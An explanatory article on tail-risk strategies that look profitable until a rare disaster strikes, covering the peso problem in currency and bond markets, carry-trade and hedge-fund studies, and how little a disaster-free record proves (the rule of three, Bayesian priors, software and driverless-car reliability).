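# Tail-risk strategies that look good until a rare catastrophe

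## Steady gains, rare ruin: the basic pattern

Tail risk is the risk of very bad and very unlikely outcomes. The name refers to the thin ends, or tails, of a probability distribution's graph, which represent the rarest outcomes. Some strategies earn a small gain almost every time but, on rare occasions, lose far more than all the earlier gains combined. Insurers that sell earthquake cover, traders who sell protection against a stock market crash, and factory managers who save money by never servicing the emergency pump all follow strategies of this kind. An AI agent that learns by trial and error can also acquire one if the disaster never occurs during training. Until the loss arrives, the strategy produces only gains, so anyone who judges it by its results will tend to rate it too highly.

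Finance supplies most of the evidence, largely because investment funds report their returns every month and investors move money in response.

### A bet with two outcomes

Take a bet that someone repeats once per period. With probability 0.99 it pays 1, and with probability 0.01 it costs 150. Its expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51

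On average, then, the bettor loses about half a unit per period, and after 10,000 periods would almost certainly be far behind. Over 50 periods things look different. The chance of escaping the loss is 0.99 in one period, 0.99 × 0.99 in two, and 0.99^50, or 0.605, in fifty. Over 100 periods it is still 0.366. In general, if the disaster has the same probability p in every period, and the periods are independent of one another, the probability of a clean record (a run of observations in which the rare disaster has not occurred) lasting n periods is

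(1 − p)^n

After 50 periods, the most likely result is a profit of 50, but the average over all possible runs is a loss of 25.5. The two differ because about four runs in ten contain at least one disaster, and a single disaster leaves the bettor down 101.

If a thousand people made this bet independently, about 605 of them would have no losses after 50 periods. If they had all sold insurance against the same earthquake instead, either all of them would have losses or none would, so a thousand records would provide no more evidence than one.

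*Warren Buffett's 1997 Shareholder Letter*, written to the owners of his insurance and investment group, Berkshire Hathaway, illustrates the pattern with dice. An investor collects $1 million a year and must pay $50 million if a yearly throw of two dice comes up 12, a chance of 1 in 36. The expected payout is about $1.39 million a year, so the premium is far too low. Even so, the investor has a 75.4% chance of going ten years without paying anything. The odds of real hurricanes and earthquakes can't be calculated exactly, and Buffett imagined an adviser who sincerely puts the chance of a payout at 1 in 100. On that estimate, the expected payout falls to $500,000 a year and the same premium looks generous. Ten years without a payout does little to show which estimate is right, because that outcome is likely under both (about 75% if the odds are 1 in 36, and 90% if they are 1 in 100).

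### Judging before and after the outcome

A decision can be judged ex ante, using only what the decision maker could know beforehand, or ex post, by its outcome. The two-outcome bet is always a bad one ex ante, even though it looks good ex post after 50 straight periods of gains.

The same split appears in the most familiar score in investing, the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. (The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around their average.) Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, distinguishes an ex ante ratio, which uses the expected return and its true standard deviation, from an ex post ratio, which uses historical data. For the two-outcome bet, with a riskless rate of zero, the standard deviation is about 15.0 and the ex ante ratio is −0.51 / 15.0, or about −0.03 per period.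 In a clean record with identical gains, the standard deviation is zero, so the ex post ratio has no finite value. Suppose, more realistically, that the ordinary gains vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ex post ratio for a clean record is then about 2 per period, which is wrong in both sign and size.

Outcome-based evaluation means judging decision makers only by the results that actually occurred. Marginal Revolution's *Hedge fund wizards* (2008) summarises an argument by the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young that investors judge the managers of hedge funds (private, lightly regulated investment pools) this way, looking at past performance and ignoring the rest of the probability distribution the manager has created. This method works well enough for a baker or a taxi driver, whose bad days come often enough to show up in a month's takings. It fails when the most important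 outcome is also the least likely to appear in the sample.

### Pennies, steamrollers and earthquakes

Traders describe this payoff as picking up pennies (or nickels) in front of a steamroller, where the coins are the small steady gains and the steamroller is the rare loss. Popik, in *Picking up nickels in front of a steamroller*, found a version of the phrase in the *Wall Street Journal* of 8 February 1988, well before Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), which writers often credit as its source. In the 1988 version, a trader at the options firm Chicago Research and Trading spoke of picking up dimes in front of a bulldozer, and said there was a lot of money in it as long as you kept your eye on the bulldozer. By 1993 the firm's president, Joseph Ritchie, was saying that the dimes had turned into nickels and pennies. If the gains shrink while the rare loss stays the same size, a good bet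 can become a losing one even though it wins just as often.

Stulz (2007), in *Hedge Funds*, likened some funds to a company that sells earthquake insurance. In most years the company pays no claims and makes a profit, but when a disaster comes, the losses may exceed everything it has earned. An investor who looks at such a fund's volatility (how much its returns fluctuate) before the disaster may conclude that the fund is safe. The fund will also seem to have positive alpha, meaning return beyond what its exposure to market movements explains, "until the quake hits", as Stulz puts it.

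The put option is the closest thing to earthquake insurance in financial trading. It pays its holder if a price falls below a set level, while its seller collects a premium and bears the loss. Suppose a share trades at 100 and a trader sells a put with a set level of 80 for a premium of 1. If the share stays above 80 until the contract ends, the trader keeps the 1. If the share falls to 50, the trader owes 30. In *Risk and Return in Fixed-Income Arbitrage*, Duarte, Longstaff and Yu treat the steamroller strategy as equivalent to selling puts with set levels far below the current price.

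The premiums can be large. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, used the standard option-pricing formula to value a guarantee against losing more than 20% in a year. For a hypothetical, very volatile fund with an expected return of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 75%, the guarantee was worth 15.4% of the fund's value. The seller of such a guarantee collects the premium on the first day, and a fund that regularly sells options can report the premiums as performance.

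### Three bets with the same record

It would be a mistake to conclude that every strategy with small gains and a rare large loss is a bad one. Change only the size of the loss in the two-outcome bet and its merit changes completely:

| Bet | Gain (probability 0.99) | Loss (probability 0.01) | Expected value per period | Chance of 50 clean periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing bet | 1 | 150 | −0.51 | 0.605 |
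| Fairly priced risk | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0.605 |
| Good bet with an ugly tail | 1 | 50 | +0.49 | 0.605 |

After 50 periods without a loss, each of these bettors has 50 gains of 1. Studying those gains cannot distinguish the bettors, because their bets differ only in the rare loss, which has not happened.

The insurer AIG seems to have made the losing bet before the 2008 financial crisis. The economist Simon Johnson, whom Popik quotes, wrote that AIG's Financial Products division earned $2.5 billion before tax in 2005, largely by selling underpriced insurance on complex securities.

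A fairly priced risk in a real market usually pays somewhat more than zero on average, because the losses tend to come when everyone else is losing too, and people want compensation for that. Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, measured how far each stock-oriented fund's worst returns coincided with the market's worst returns, and scaled the result by the size of the losses. The funds with the highest past tail risk later earned 4.68% a year more than those with the lowest, after adjustment for seven standard risk factors. The data run from 1994 to 2012 and include the crises of 1998 and 2008, so the premium is less likely to be the product of a quiet period. Collecting it is an ordinary trade for an investor who knows it is compensation for tail risk, but it is a mistake to credit it to the manager's skill, even if the risk was fairly priced.

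There is evidence that fixed-income arbitrage, which bets that price gaps between related bonds and contracts will close, can be a good bet. After the business lost a great deal of money in 1998, Duarte and colleagues tested whether it earns small, steady gains at the risk of rare, large losses, and found little sign that it does. They simulated five common versions, scaled each to the same volatility, and found positive average excess returns in all five. Most had positively skewed returns, meaning that the occasional large gains outweighed the occasional large losses. The versions that needed the most elaborate models generally kept significant positive returns after adjustment for stock and bond market risk.

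That verdict depends on the years the data cover. One of the five versions, swap spread arbitrage, can make money so long as the gap between two short-term interest rates (what banks charge one another, and what lenders charge on loans secured by Treasury bonds) stays small. The gap averaged 0.27 percentage points in the paper's data, which run from 1988 to 2004, but the paper notes that a similar gap widened to nearly 5 points in 1974. The sample includes neither 1974 nor 2008, so it can't show any negative skew those years might have caused. In response to this objection, the paper argues that several of the market factors it adjusts for are themselves sensitive to sudden crises, so the remaining returns are not just payment for a disaster still to come. The argument is reasonable, though it relies on the next crisis resembling those that moved the factors before.

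### Bearing a risk knowingly, and hiding it

Even a good bet can ruin someone who stakes too much on it. In the version that loses only 50, a bettor who starts with 40 units of capital goes bankrupt if the loss comes in any of the first ten periods, which has a probability of just under 10%. A bettor who starts with 400 units can easily absorb the same loss. The bet has the same expected value for both, so a bettor also has to consider how large the loss could be and whether they have enough capital to cover it.

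Berkshire Hathaway sells exactly the product in Stulz's comparison, and it estimates its worst-case loss. In the 1997 letter, Buffett put the group's worst-case loss from catastrophe insurance at about $600 million after tax, the most it could lose under its policy with the California Earthquake Authority, and noted that this was about 1% of Berkshire's market value. Twenty years later, according to *Berkshire’s 14-Year Insurance Win Streak Comes to an End* (2018), his experts put the annual probability of a US catastrophe with $400 billion or more of insured losses at about 2%. Buffett added that no one knows the correct figure, and claimed that no other company was so well prepared. At 2% a year, the probability of fourteen years without such an event is about 0.75, so a run of that length would be weak grounds for cutting the estimate.

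Berkshire had made an underwriting profit (premiums less claims and costs) for fourteen straight years before hurricanes and wildfires ended the run in 2017. Its insurance businesses lost $2.2 billion after tax on underwriting that year, compared with a gain of $1.4 billion the year before, according to Intelligent Insurer's *2017 cats hit Berkshire Hathaway profits* (2018). The group as a whole still reported record profits. Berkshire was bearing tail risk knowingly, which means estimating the risk in advance, knowing the maximum loss or at least having a scenario for it, and holding enough capital to cover it.

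A hidden tail exposure is a position or habit that would cause a huge loss in a rare event but does not show in the results so far. It can be hidden without deceit, as in the case of Buffett's adviser, who is sincere but has the wrong odds. The test is whether the people who would bear the loss know about it, which is separate from whether the bet is good. An insurer can fully disclose its exposure and still charge too little for it, and a fund can conceal a tail risk that its investors would have been happy to accept at the price.

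### How a clean record enlarges the exposure

The error does more harm when it influences decisions, as it often does. Scores rise because the sample lacks the disaster, high scorers are selected or paid more, and exposure to the disaster grows.

Samples lack disasters because they cover too few years. Lo calculated that an analyst would need 475 years of history to estimate an event's yearly probability with a standard error of one percentage point, if the true probability were 5%. Economists call the resulting error of inference the peso problem, after the Mexican currency.

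Once the score has risen, people act on it. Many investors extrapolate from past returns, as Stulz notes, and the typical hedge fund manager keeps 15 to 25% of profits above some threshold without owing a matching share of losses. Choosing the best record among many funds makes the problem worse. In a calculation by Lo, thirty funds have no skill and differ only by luck, yet the best of them shows an average Sharpe ratio of 2.04. His example includes no hidden tail risk. When some funds do carry it, part of the luck that puts them at the top is that the disaster hasn't happened yet.

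Exposure can then grow for more than one reason. Agarwal and colleagues found more tail risk in funds whose fee contracts gave managers stronger incentives, which fits the sequence. They also found more in funds that had recently done badly. This is less consistent with the sequence and suggests that some managers take on tail risk to catch up rather than because a clean record has encouraged them.

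Catastrophe insurance in 1997 followed the sequence more closely. No disaster caused huge insured losses that year, and almost all of Berkshire's catastrophe premiums became profit. Meanwhile, investors who knew little about underwriting were entering the business through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster strikes. Their money pushed premiums down, so anyone selling cover earned less for taking the same hurricane risk. Buffett told shareholders that Berkshire would sell less catastrophe insurance in 1998.

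## The peso problem: drawing conclusions from data that lack the rare event

From 1954 until August 1976, the Mexican government held the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar, or 8 cents per peso. Yet traders persistently priced the peso below 8 cents in forward contracts, which set a price now for currency to be delivered later. Economists call that gap a forward discount. While the peg held, the peso was still worth 8 cents when the contracts came due, so the forward price proved too low every time. After the government abandoned the peg, the peso soon lost more than a third of its value.

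Many economists attribute the phrase "peso problem" to Milton Friedman, though its exact origin is unknown. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, credited Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing how the Mexican peso episode disrupts statistical tests of whether markets forecast well. William Krasker used the phrase in the title of a journal article in 1980, and Saúl Lizondo published a formal model of the Mexican case in 1983. The idea soon spread beyond currencies, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) uses the name for any case in which prices reflect an extreme but possible outcome, making a market look flawed when it may be working properly.

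### Why rational forecasts look biased

Suppose traders see a 10% chance that the peso will fall from 8.0 cents to 5.0 cents before a forward contract comes due. If they want no extra reward for bearing risk, the forward price equals the expected value:

0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 7.7 cents

If the peg holds, the peso ends 0.3 cents above the forward price. If it breaks, the peso ends 2.7 cents below. Weighted by their probabilities, the errors cancel (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0), so the forecast is unbiased. But in any sample that stops before the devaluation, every error is +0.3 cents. A standard test for bias compares the average error with the scatter of the errors. Here the errors have no scatter, so the forecast looks certain to be biased, and more months of the same peg seem to confirm it.

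The investor on the other side buys pesos forward at 7.7 cents and sells them at 8.0, making almost 4% on every contract until the peg breaks. This is the fairly priced bet of the previous section, with an expected gain of zero and a perfect record so far. Because the data don't yet include a devaluation, an economist looking at the forward price might wrongly conclude that the market is irrational, and a client looking at the investor's profits might wrongly conclude that the investor is skilled.

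The 10% figure is only an illustration. A peg with a 10% chance of breaking each month would have less than one chance in a trillion of lasting 22 years, so rational traders must have thought the monthly risk was well below 10% for most of the period. A long calm therefore limits how much risk traders in a peso problem could plausibly have expected.

Obstfeld showed that an unseen event can also make markets appear to forecast in the wrong direction. If traders forecast well and want no reward for risk, the dollar should lose value one point faster when the US interest rate is one point above the foreign rate, which gives a regression slope of 1. In data from February 1975 to January 1985, the estimated slopes were −2.19 for the yen, −1.78 for the German mark, −1.48 for the pound and −0.48 for the French franc. All four have the wrong sign, though the estimates are imprecise, especially the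 one for the mark.

His model produces this pattern with rational traders. In each period they see a fixed chance that the money supply will jump permanently, which would weaken the currency. They allow for the jump in advance, so the currency is already weaker than the current money supply would make it. Each period that passes without the jump, traders expect a slightly smaller one, and the currency recovers a little. Traders keep forecasting a fall and the currency keeps rising, as long as the jump doesn't come. The forecast errors and their variance also look predictable from past data. In a sample long enough to include jumps at their proper frequency, the forecasts no longer look biased or wrong about direction. The variance of the errors stays predictable, because it actually differs before and after a jump.

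### A sample with the wrong mix of states

In Mexico the event did not occur until 1976, but inference can also go wrong when an event does occur in the sample, but too seldom. *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies* (Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall, 2001) follows Martin Evans's 1996 survey, *Peso Problems*, in defining a peso problem as a substantial difference between the frequencies of different states in the sample and their ex ante probabilities that distorts statistical inference. Strictly, this definition covers samples with too many bad years as well as too few.

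Bekaert and colleagues applied the definition to the expectations hypothesis, the theory that a long-term interest rate equals the average short-term rate investors expect over the life of the bond, plus a constant. A small example shows how a shift to a different pattern of interest rates, called a change of regime, can make a true theory look false.

Suppose the one-year rate is 6%, with a 20% chance of jumping to 14% next year. The expected rate next year is 7.6%. The two-year rate is the average of 6% and 7.6%, which is 6.8%, so the spread between the two-year and one-year rates is 0.8 points. A year later the two-year bond has one year left to run, and the theory predicts that its yield will have risen to 7.6%, also by 0.8 points. If the jump doesn't happen, the yield falls 0.8 points to 6%.

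If this repeats over many years, and the chance of a jump varies but no jump ever occurs, a regression of the change in the bond's yield on the spread gives a slope of −1 when it should give +1. A second regression, which tests whether the spread predicts the average short rate over the bond's life, gives a slope of 0 when it should also give 1.

US data show a similar pattern. For five-year bonds between 1972 and 1996, Bekaert and colleagues estimated a slope of −4.2 in the first regression and 0.68 in the second. In Britain, where high and volatile rates were more common, the slopes were 0.87 and 1.43, and the evidence against the theory was weakest.

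It is hard to estimate the probability of an event that hardly appears in the sample, so they borrowed data from other countries. The five-year US rate peaked at 15.9% in the early 1980s. If the expectations hypothesis holds, investors then expected short rates to average about that much over the next five years, and given the usual scatter, a rate of 23% would not have been very surprising. Yet the highest US short rate in the sample was 16.3%, and it came six months before the five-year rate peaked. Short rates did rise above 19% in Italy, Japan and Australia.

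So they assumed that interest rates in seven countries (these three, plus Germany, Sweden, Britain and the United States) all followed one process with three regimes. In the high regime, rates tend towards 13.4%, and the typical monthly shock is more than three times as large as in the middle regime. The chance of moving from the middle regime to the high one increases with the current rate. They estimated that a country spends 14.9% of its time in the high regime in the long run. The United States spent 11% of its time there, almost all of it between 1979 and 1982.

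They then simulated 200,000 histories of 297 months each, in which the expectations hypothesis was true by construction, and ran the two regressions on every history. Most of the evidence against the theory became weaker. Among the individual slopes, only the −4.2 for five-year US bonds was still too extreme at the 1% level. But when they tested all six slopes for a country together, they rejected the theory for the United States, Britain and Germany, with a significance level of 0.005% in the US case.

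A mixed explanation did better. Letting the extra return that investors require on long bonds vary moderately over time made the peso effects larger. With both effects included, tests no longer rejected the model for one-year and three-year bonds, though they still rejected it for five-year bonds.

The simulations also suggest why the peso problem could not be the full explanation. Negative slopes in the first regression typically came from simulated histories that spent less than 7% of the time in the high regime, whereas the US figure is 11%. Treating seven countries as draws from one process is also a strong assumption, as Bekaert and colleagues acknowledge. If the United States was less prone to very high rates than the other countries, the pooled data exaggerate its peso problem, and even the exaggerated problem was not a sufficient explanation.

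### When the expected change does come

The years 1979 to 1982 contain another peso problem, in which the anticipated event was a fall in interest rates. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stopped steering interest rates and began to target a measure of bank reserves. The average one-month rate on dollar deposits held outside the United States rose to 15.3%, from 7.6% in the mid-1970s. Press reports suggested that many in the market thought the policy politically unsustainable, and the Federal Reserve abandoned it in late 1982.

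Lewis (1991), in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, asked whether the expectation of a drop in interest rates explained the poor returns on three-month deposits compared with one-month deposits renewed twice. If traders see a chance that rates will soon drop, they will accept a lower three-month rate. Until the drop happens, three-month deposits earn less than one-month deposits renewed at the high rate.

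Unlike someone studying an unbroken peg, Lewis could observe the second regime before October 1979 and after September 1982, so she could estimate what rates would look like once the policy had changed. Assuming a constant probability, she estimated that market participants saw a 26% to 29% chance of a change within a month. When she let the probability vary, it ranged from about 4% in the spring of 1980 to 48% in the summer of 1981, when short rates reached record levels. Statistical tests did not reject the model.

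The constant estimate is hard to take literally. If the policy had a 26% chance of ending each month, the probability of its lasting three years would be well under 1 in 10,000. Even at about 10% a month, two standard errors below the estimate, that probability would be about 2%. Either traders were too quick to expect a change, or the monthly probability of one was much lower for long stretches, as Lewis's varying estimates allow. The estimates also depend heavily on the assumption that traders did not expect the Federal Reserve to switch policy and then switch back within two months. Before Lewis imposed it, the one-month "probabilities" were negative and the two-month ones were above 1.

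### The carry trade and the price of protection

Traders can buy insurance against a crash, and the price of that insurance is evidence about the crash even if it never happens. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues used this idea in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (2008, revised 2010) to study the carry trade, in which a trader borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The trader keeps the difference unless the high-rate currency loses enough value against the other to wipe it out.

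Between 1976 and 2009, the trade, spread equally over as many as 20 currencies, had an average annual payoff of 4.8% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.37 for the US stock market. During the financial crisis, its cumulative value fell by only 10.7% between July 2008 and February 2009, while US shares lost about half their value from peak to trough. The payoffs had no statistically significant relation to stock returns, consumption growth or the other standard measures of risk. A plausible remaining explanation is the risk of a rare event that did not occur in this period.

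Burnside and colleagues tested for a peso problem by constructing a hedged version of the trade. When buying a currency forward, the trader also buys a put option on it, which sets a floor under the price; when selling a currency forward, the trader buys a call option (the right to buy at a set price), which caps the cost of delivering it. The worst possible payoff is then known in advance. On six major currencies from February 1987 to April 2009, the unhedged trade earned 2.96% a year and the hedged trade 1.58%.

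From these returns they could work out the size of the unseen loss. The reasoning uses a quantity that economists call the stochastic discount factor, which measures how much investors value an extra dollar in a given state of the world. It is high in bad times, when money is scarce. Neither version of the trade requires any money up front, so in equilibrium its gains and losses, weighted by this factor, should cancel:

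(1 − p) × A + p × M × L = 0

(1 − p) × A_h + p × M × L_h = 0

Here p is the monthly probability of the rare state, and M is the value of a dollar in that state relative to its average value in normal times. A is the average weighted payoff of the unhedged trade in normal times, L is its payoff in the rare state, and A_h and L_h are the same quantities for the hedged trade. Since p and M appear in both equations, they cancel, which leaves

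L = L_h × A / A_h

The options fix L_h at an average loss of 1.05% in a month. The raw monthly averages for A and A_h are 0.25% and 0.13%, which gives a loss of about 2.0%. The full estimate, which accounts for how investors valued money from month to month, is 2.16%, with a standard error of 0.59 percentage points.

That loss is only about 1.3 standard deviations below the average month, so it would not stand out in the trade's record. A loss this small can offset years of good returns only if it comes at a very bad time for investors. Burnside and colleagues assumed a disaster probability of 1.7% a year, or 0.14% a month, and estimated M at about 93, meaning that investors value a dollar in the rare state about 93 times as highly as a dollar in normal times. At that probability, a sample of 268 months has a 68% chance of containing no such event.

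This hidden tail exposure differs from the steamroller kind. The danger depends on when the loss arrives, so an investor who asks only how much the strategy could lose would miss it.

Other work on currency options also casts doubt on a giant crash as the explanation, though it differs on how much of the return the fear of one explains. In Burnside and colleagues' six-currency data, buying protection removed almost half of the trade's average payoff. That overstates the price of crash insurance, because their options had strike prices close to the current exchange rate and so paid out on ordinary declines too. They report that Jakub Jurek (2008) hedged with options that pay only after a large move, and that the remaining payoffs were still positive and highly significant. They also cite David Bates (1996), who studied options on the mark and the yen from 1984 to 1992 and argued that feared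 large losses could not explain why interest rate gaps predict exchange rates so badly. A second set of option prices raised Burnside and colleagues' estimate of the unseen loss to about 4%, which is still not catastrophic.

All these results concern major floating currencies, so they provide little reassurance about pegged currencies like the peso, which barely move for years and then lose a third or more of their value.

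### Rare disasters and the return on shares

The same argument may explain the equity premium, the amount by which shares have outperformed safe assets. In the United States it has averaged about six percentage points a year, which standard models can reproduce only if people are extremely averse to ordinary fluctuations in consumption. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors also fear a rare economic collapse that is missing from the usual data, and Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006 with evidence on the disasters that many countries suffered in the twentieth century. In *Non Falsified Expectations and Asset Pricing*, Danthine and Donaldson (1999) added a very small probability of a depression to a standard model of the business cycle. Looking at periods in which the depression never arrives, they obtained a premium of 6.2% with only moderate aversion to risk. *Peso Problems in the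 Estimation of the C-CAPM* shows that estimates of risk aversion from models linking asset returns to consumption are implausible because they are biased by a catastrophe that investors expected but that did not happen to occur in the sample.

### Can an unseen event explain anything?

Critics can fairly object that a defender of the peso explanation can always find a disaster that fits. Suppose a strategy earns 0.25% a month more than it should. A 1% monthly chance of losing about 25% would cancel the gain, and so would a 0.5% chance of losing about 50%. The excess return alone can't determine both the probability and the size of the loss. Obstfeld, drawing on work by Robert Flood and Peter Garber, made a related point about speculative bubbles, in which prices rise only because people expect them to keep rising. In the data, a bubble looks just like a reasonable expectation of a policy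 change that hasn't happened yet.

Burnside and colleagues acknowledge the objection that some values of M and L will always fit the average payoff, so they test whether the same rare event can also explain returns on US shares. Hedging turned the average gain on shares of 6.87% a year into an average loss of 4.79%. The implied loss on shares in the rare state is 18.8% in a month, and the implied M is about 68, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 93 they obtained from currencies. The two estimates could easily have disagreed, so the result supports their explanation. However, the currency estimate has a standard error of 47.5, so only a large disagreement would have been detectable.

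Burnside and colleagues assume that their sample contains no peso event, but it includes October 1987, when shares fell by 23.0%, and October 2008, when they fell by 18.5%. A stock market loss of the size they infer for a peso event has therefore already happened, without the extreme scarcity of money that is supposed to accompany it. Only the value of M in their event is unprecedented, and nobody observes M directly.

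In the simplest standard model, when consumption falls by a fraction b, the value of an extra dollar rises by a factor of (1 − b)^(−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk. If consumption fell by 60%, an M of 93 would require a γ of about 5, which many economists would accept. A 30% fall would require a γ of nearly 13, which many would consider too high. The explanation therefore needs either a collapse on the scale of a devastating war or a smaller fall and unusually risk-averse people.

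Data from other countries also constrain peso explanations. Bekaert and colleagues estimated the frequency of high interest rates from seven countries, so they could not simply choose a probability that fit the US results, and the expectations hypothesis failed their joint test. A peso explanation can evidently be refuted if researchers set the probability and size of the rare event without using the anomaly they are trying to explain.

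Option prices alone can't separate p from M, because they reveal only the product of the two. When Burnside and colleagues tried higher probabilities, M fell to about 35 at one event per 268 months and to about 12 at 1.11% a month, but p multiplied by M stayed close to 0.13. A high price for protection may therefore mean that the event is likely, or that it is unlikely but people dread it. The difference matters to anyone judging a strategy in advance, because the strategy's expected value depends on p and not on M. Burnside and colleagues took their p from outside the currency market, using an estimate by Emi Nakamura and colleagues based on more than a century of consumption data from 24 countries.

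## What a record without disasters can prove

Even without the kind of outside evidence Burnside and colleagues used, a record without disasters puts a plausible upper limit, but only an upper limit, on the failure rate. The longer the record, the lower that limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation n times without a death, and each operation carries the same independent risk p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible risk, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

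(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If no disaster has occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk per trial is about 3/n. If the risk were any higher, a record with no disasters would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to apply it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero and n is above 30. They credited the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

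For the two-outcome bet, which gains 1 or loses 150, 50 clean periods give an upper limit of about 6% on the probability of a loss in each period. The bet breaks even when that probability is 1 in 151, or 0.66%, so the record is compatible with a loss rate almost nine times the break-even rate. Ruling out a losing bet at 95% confidence would take 451 clean periods. In general, if the rare loss is L times the usual gain, it takes roughly 3 × L clean periods.

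### Measuring a rate takes longer than limiting it

Lo's figure of 475 years answers a harder question, which is how much data it takes to estimate a rate to a given precision. The usual estimate is the share of years in which the event occurred. Over T years its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√(p × (1 − p) / T)

With p at 5% and a standard error of one percentage point, T = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes only 59 years without a disaster. Rarer events require longer records. If the standard error is to stay at a fifth of the true rate, as in Lo's example, an event with a yearly probability of 1% requires 2,475 years.

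The formula is also misleading when the record contains no disasters. The observed share is then zero, and substituting it for p gives a standard error of zero, as if the data had proved the disaster impossible.

### What to expect from the next trial

An upper limit is not a best guess. Bayesian statistics supplies one by starting from a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about p held before the data arrive, and reweighting those beliefs by how well each value of p predicts the record. With a uniform prior, every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After n clean trials each rate carries a weight of (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average of p is

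[1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1 / (n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

That average is the probability that the next trial fails. After 50 clean trials it is 1 in 52, or 1.9%.

A uniform prior sounds neutral, but it implies a 50% chance that the very first trial fails, which nobody believes of an airliner. Other priors give very different answers:

| Prior belief about the failure rate | After 10 clean trials | After 100 | After 1,000 |
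|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.3% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys (another "neutral" prior, with more weight near 0 and 1) | 4.5% | 0.50% | 0.050% |
| Centred on 1 in 100 | 0.91% | 0.50% | 0.091% |
| Centred on 1 in 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.0099% | 0.0091% |

The last two rows use beta distributions equivalent to 100 and 10,000 earlier trials. After ten trials, the highest estimate is more than 800 times the lowest. After a thousand, it is still 11 times the lowest, and the optimist's estimate has barely changed. The estimates from the two "neutral" priors differ by a factor of about two however long the clean record runs.

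*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses this conflict to argue for putting real knowledge into the prior. It also warns that using the 95% limit as an estimate, in order to be cautious, can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such figures compounds the pessimism. If a machine has ten independent parts that have each passed 300 trials, the rule of three gives each part a limit of 1%, and adding the limits gives 10% for the machine. But if the ten risks added up to 10%, a clean record on all ten parts would be next to impossible. Together, the trials limit the machine's failure rate to about 1%.

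In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that must have an even chance of running a million hours without failing, but can be tested for only a thousand. They looked for a prior that would justify believing in a 50% chance after a test with no failures. One such prior already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and others started even closer to 50%. The test raised that probability by about four percentage points at most, so nearly all the confidence was there before the test began.

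### Software that must almost never fail

Regulators ask for safety levels that make this problem severe. The best-known requirement, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because Littlewood and Strigini note that at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

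They calculated that, with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected wait of 1,141,550 years for one failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

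Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed each bug as it appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from about 11% after two fixes to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

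Debugging slows down because the most frequent bugs show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite an IBM study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Using several independently written versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs helps less than one might expect, because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others.

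One fair objection is that some complex systems plainly are very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But the evidence came from many copies already in service, and it predates a large outage in January 1990.

The second is that computers have become fast enough to simulate enormous amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in a review of their earlier paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The main doubts are then whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones, including the dangerous ones, and whether the checking program can recognise a wrong answer, rather than whether there have been enough trials.

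### Miles without a death

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That figure again comes from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

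That is the best case. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same tests take far fewer miles when they count injuries instead. It takes 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that the cars match human drivers, and 161 million miles of driving to show a 20% improvement.

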